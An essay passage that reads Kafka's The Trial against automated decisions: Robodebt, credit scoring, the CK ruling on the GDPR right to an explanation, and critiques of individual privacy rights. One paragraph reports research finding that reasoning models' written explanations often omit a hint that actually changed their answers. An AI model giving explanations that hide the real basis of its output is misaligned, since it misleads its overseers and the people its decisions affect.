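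Officials concealed the weakness of their legal case. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not support averaging of this kind. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It accepted such rulings for the individuals concerned but kept sending debts to other recipients, who could not cite the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Titorelli similarly tells K. that the legendary acquittals of earlier times cannot be cited in court, since the court's final decisions are not published.

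Robodebt began to collapse in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had raised against one woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism," and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

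Robodebt shows that a process can resemble the novel even if its algorithm is easy to explain. The algorithm was almost perfectly explainable in the technical sense, because anyone who had the two figures could repeat the calculation. People were helpless because the agency put the burden of proof on them and ignored the rulings against it. This also counts against treating learned models as the main source of Kafkaesque decisions, although an inscrutable model can make an injustice harder to find.

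### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Every obstacle K. meets in *The Trial* is a person or a rule that people apply, so the novel is hardly evidence that computers are worse than officials. Defenders of automated decisions can also say that officials and judges are black boxes too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold software to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet.

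Some psychological evidence suggests that people can be wrong about why they made a decision. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. A loan officer who turns down an applicant may be just as wrong about her own reasons. Software is easier to test, because testers can submit the same application a thousand times with one detail changed.

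The best reply is that people need a stated reason they can dispute, and someone with the power to change the decision if the reason is bad. They don't need to see inside an official's head. A judge's written reasons may leave out what really swayed her, but an appeal court can still check them against the evidence and the law. Houston's teachers could not check their scores in this way. Pasquale makes a similar point about car engines, which few drivers understand but which they can judge by whether the car gets them there. Software can be tested too, but that is little help if its owner forbids it. Trade secrecy makes it practically impossible to judge a credit score by its results, because outsiders can't test whether it is valid or fair.

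Scale also matters, because a bad rule in a national system affects everyone it covers before the first appeal is heard, many more people than a prejudiced loan officer could harm from her desk.

Adding a person to a system does not necessarily make it fair. A Mother Jones account of American credit-report disputes describes workers at overseas subcontractors who spend about two minutes on each complaint. They reduce it to a code of one to three digits, such as the one for "account not his/hers," and send a form to the creditor. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas said she had lost out on jobs and credit because her file was mixed up with that of a felon with the same name and birthday. The account calls the process a "Kafkaesque no man's land" and says the only way out is through the courts.

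## Would a right to an explanation have helped Josef K.?

If K.'s court does wrong by hiding the charge, the obvious remedies are notice, reasons and a hearing. K. does get a hearing. On the first Sunday he makes a long speech attacking the court, and the judge tells him as he leaves, "you have robbed yourself of the advantages" that a hearing gives someone under arrest. The judge doesn't say what those advantages are, and K. still hasn't heard the charge. Lawyers who worry about automated decisions have therefore concentrated on notice and reasons. Many want a right to an explanation, which would legally entitle people to learn how an institution reached an automated decision about them.

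### Due process for credit scores

Two law professors, Citron and Pasquale (2014), proposed an early plan of this kind in *The Scored Society*. They argued that credit bureaus ought to follow fair procedures because the bureaus have so much influence over who gets a home or a job. They didn't claim that the law already required this, since the American constitutional right to due process protects people from the government and credit bureaus are private companies.

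American borrowers could already inspect their credit history and dispute mistakes in it. They could also get their score and four "key factors" behind it, but these were phrases like "too many revolving accounts," which are common even among people with high scores. Nobody had to tell a borrower how much each factor counted. She couldn't find out, for instance, whether paying off a debt sixty days overdue would raise her score.

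Citron and Pasquale wanted scoring systems to keep an audit trail, a permanent record of the correlations and inferences behind each score. An official like K.'s supervisor could then look up a reason he didn't know himself. They also suggested software that lets people see how changes to their records would affect their scores. Suppose a woman has a bill thirty days overdue. She can pay it now with a payday loan at a ruinous interest rate, or work overtime and pay it in forty days. The loan might be worth taking if leaving the bill unpaid for sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, but not if it would lower it by five. Canada already offered would-be immigrants a similar tool that showed how much learning French or earning a degree would improve their chances.

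The plan relied on government oversight as well as on the borrower. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would have access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and would test the systems on invented applicants. Scoring systems would need a licence before employers, insurers or health care companies could use them.

Credit bureaus object that people would game a system they understood. Citron and Pasquale concede that if everyone learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, people desperate for a loan would be the most likely to open four. But most signs of good credit are hard to fake, and neutral experts could examine a formula in confidence if publishing it would do real damage.

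### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law now gives people a right of this kind, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what it means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her as unable to afford it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting." She then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since losing. CK sued the city, and in 2022 the Vienna court asked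 the EU's highest court what the agency had to disclose. K.'s whole trial takes one year, but the EU court answered only in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union read these words as a genuine right to an explanation. A company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest such decisions, which the same law gives them, unless they first understand the reasons.

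The Court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank could tell the woman who was refused a loan that it would have approved her if she had owed €3,000 less. Handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation doesn't meet the duty, because neither is short or clear enough to count as an explanation. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that the system is too complicated.

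*The Trial* contains a good illustration of why the Court ruled out bare formulas. Block, a merchant and another of Huld's clients, spends a day reading the same page of legal papers that Huld has lent him. Huld doubts that Block has understood any of it. He lent the papers only to give Block an idea of how hard a lawyer's work is.

The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Houston teachers had no comparable way to get their formula examined.

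### Who has to explain, and from when?

The European right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a credit agency could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank, however, may not know how the agency calculated the number. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

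Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further, because it applies even if an official made the final decision. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

It is less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems of this type from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendment leaves alone keep their original dates. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the article that defines which systems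 count as high-risk was also postponed, so a bank could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system to explain.

The amended Act also exempts systems that were already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could argue that Article 86 never requires it to give an explanation. For now, someone refused a loan has a better claim under the GDPR.

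### When the explanation is false

The Vienna court had noticed that the information the agency did give CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit. Yet the phone company had evidently relied on an assessment that showed the opposite.

Suppose an agency rates a customer out of 100 for her age, her sex and her address, and weights the three ratings equally. A customer rated 90, 80 and 85 scores 85. If the phone company's cutoff is 50 but it turns her down, someone must have used other data or weights. She could spend months proving that her address deserves a 95 without changing the decision.

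The Vienna court feared that the right would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect information. Its appointed expert said that CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. So that she could check this, the expert said, the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give CK a right to that whole list. It said that the agency must explain how it reached her actual result and why this differed from the one it had sent her. If checking the explanation requires protected material, CK depends on a regulator or court to find out whether she has been told the truth.

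Language models can also give false explanations without anyone intending to deceive. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence of its honesty.

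Both models are old, and many credit scores come from much simpler software whose calculations an expert can retrace. The finding matters most if an institution lets a language model make a decision and then passes on the model's own explanation of it.

A false reason can leave a person worse off than no reason. If a bank blames a loan applicant's debts when its software marked her down for her postcode, she may spend a year paying off the debts and be refused again. An appeal doesn't help much, because disproving the stated reason leaves the real one in place. The law could address this by holding institutions to the reasons they give, so that a bank would have to reconsider once an applicant had disproved its reason. Banks would then have a motive to check their explanations before sending them.

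### Kafka as an argument against control

In their 2024 essay, Solove and Hartzog argue that rights like these are the wrong place to start. They divide privacy law into two models. The individual control model relies on people to manage their own data through consent and rights, such as the right to see, correct or delete records. The societal structure model limits what organisations may do with data, whatever individuals choose. They think the individual control model is doomed, and that most privacy laws follow it, including much of the GDPR.

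Solove and Hartzog argue partly on practical grounds that people have too many accounts to manage and can't know enough about what companies do with their data to weigh the risks. They also draw on Kafka's fiction, in which people submit to authority even when nobody forces them to. The son in "The Judgment" drowns himself because his father tells him to, and the man from the country in "Before the Law" waits for permission until he dies. Solove and Hartzog conclude that people who receive power over their data "often will give it right back."

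Solove and Hartzog take this view of Kafka's characters from the legal scholar Robin West, who in 1985 used his fiction to attack Richard Posner's economic theory of law. Posner held that people enter into transactions only to make themselves better off. If that is true, a person's consent is good evidence that a deal benefits them. West replied that Kafka's characters seek out authority and often consent because they want to obey. Solove and Hartzog apply her point to the "accept" button on a website. A company can treat a click as proof that a customer agreed to the bargain, when the customer was only doing what the screen seemed to require.

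Solove and Hartzog find behaviour like that of Kafka's characters outside fiction. Stanley Milgram's experiments showed how readily people follow cruel orders. Laura Brandimarte and colleagues found in 2012 that technology meant to give people more control over their information led them to reveal more of it. An unpublished 2023 manuscript by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen found that people often blame themselves when a company uses their data in ways they didn't expect or want. Solove and Hartzog compare this to the guilt of Kafka's characters, but they give no figures from the study, so it's hard to say how common the reaction is.

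Solove and Hartzog's oddest example is "In the Penal Colony," which Kafka wrote in 1914 while working on *The Trial*. An officer shows a visiting explorer a machine that executes prisoners by writing on their bodies with needles. He then climbs in himself, and the machine breaks down and kills him. They compare the officer to people who fill their homes with smart doorbells and other devices despite the warnings.

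The officer is a poor stand-in for a customer, because he runs the machine, believes in the justice it delivers, and climbs in only after the explorer has refused to help him save it. The story is more relevant to explanations. The officer's prisoner doesn't know his sentence, because the machine is supposed to spend twelve hours writing on his skin the law he has broken. The officer claims that prisoners begin to decipher the words around the sixth hour, when it is far too late to dispute them. He also shows the explorer the drawings that direct the needles, but the explorer sees only a maze of crossing lines. If a company published its source code, most of its customers would be just as unable to understand it.

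### Does K. give his rights away?

Some passages in *The Trial* support Solove and Hartzog better than the ones they cite. On the morning of his arrest, K. asks whether he may telephone a friend who is a public prosecutor, and the supervisor agrees but says he can't see the point. K. takes offence and refuses to make the call, even when the supervisor urges him to. At the first hearing, K. tells the judge that the proceedings are valid only if he recognises them, but almost immediately gives up the power he has claimed by saying he will recognise them for the moment, out of pity.

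However, neither scene shows K. giving up anything that would have worked. His friend belongs to the ordinary legal system, and nothing in the book suggests that system has any authority over this court. K. also resists more than Solove and Hartzog suggest when they say he accepts the court's legitimacy. He denounces the court at his hearing, dismisses his lawyer, and at the end refuses to take the knife and kill himself. Kafka never gives him a right that an official has to respect, so we can't know from the novel what he would have done with one.

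The same is true of the man from the country. He has no way to make the doorkeeper decide, and nobody to complain to if the doorkeeper says no. If the law had required an answer within a month and let him appeal to someone else, he might still have sat on his stool, but readers would have a much better reason to blame his character.

Hartzog is less sure about human nature than the essay suggests. In *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview, he said that he and Solove had debated whether Kafka shows systems that set people up to fail or a human tendency towards self-betrayal, and had settled on perhaps a bit of both. He also called people's reasons for exposing their data "completely justified," since they need to apply for jobs and get on with their lives. This is a good argument against relying on consent, and it doesn't assume that people crave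 authority.

A right to an explanation also works differently from consent. A website asks for consent before anything has gone wrong, when the visitor wants to get to the next page, whereas people ask for an explanation after a refusal, when they have a reason to care about the answer. CK pursued hers for years, so she hardly submitted. Solove and Hartzog could fairly answer that very few people would do the same over a cheap phone contract, and that a right requiring so much persistence is not much use.

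Solove and Hartzog's best argument, which doesn't depend on Kafka, is that software that learns judges one person from data about millions of others. A bank may turn down a loan applicant because earlier borrowers with similar records failed to repay, and control over her own file gives her no say over theirs. An explanation wouldn't settle whether the bank should judge her that way. Solove and Hartzog quote Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who argue that institutions should justify the design of their models to regulators with real power rather than to individuals.

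Under the societal structure model, the law would ban some uses of data and restrict others. Companies would also owe a duty of loyalty, like a trustee's, that would forbid them to use data against the interests of people who trusted them. People would have this protection without having to ask for it, just as a rule against arrest without charge would have helped K. even if he had done nothing. But lawmakers would have to write the rules, and Hartzog accepted in the interview that they could be paternalistic or reckless. He wanted to keep some room for individual choice, with basic protections for people "no matter what they choose."

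### Requests that help other people

In *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), Pasquale defends individual rights by pointing out that they can benefit more than the person who uses them. He discusses the right to an explanation together with data access, which lets people inspect and copy the data a company holds about them. Unions, journalists and campaign groups have used access requests to expose troubling practices. Gig workers have organised around access to their data to improve their position against the companies they work for, and consumers have used access to their data to bring lawsuits over allegedly fraudulent investments.

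Pooling records through a union answers part of the complaint that rights burden individuals. One driver who gets her records from a delivery company may learn only that her rating fell in March. If a union collects the records of five hundred drivers, it can check whether ratings fall for everyone who turns down night shifts. Most of the drivers only have to send a request, and the union can do the analysis.

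Pasquale also thinks economic studies of data protection are lopsided, because they quantify its costs to companies but mention its benefits only occasionally. He acknowledges that the existing rights are inadequate. American credit law still doesn't require lenders to disclose the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending, and at least one European credit bureau has used trade secrecy to limit its duties under the GDPR.

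CK's case shows how a personal right can change the rules for others. She asked about one refused contract, and the judgment in her case ruled out Austria's general exemption for business secrets. Personal rights also depend on structural rules, since hers means little unless a regulator or court examines what the agency wants to hide.

The accused in *The Trial* never get this far. K. sees a corridor of them waiting in the court's attic offices, and Block, whose case has lasted more than five years, later tells him that they hardly ever act together. Block says the court examines each case separately and a group can achieve nothing against it. Block has secretly hired five lawyers besides Huld and is negotiating with a sixth.
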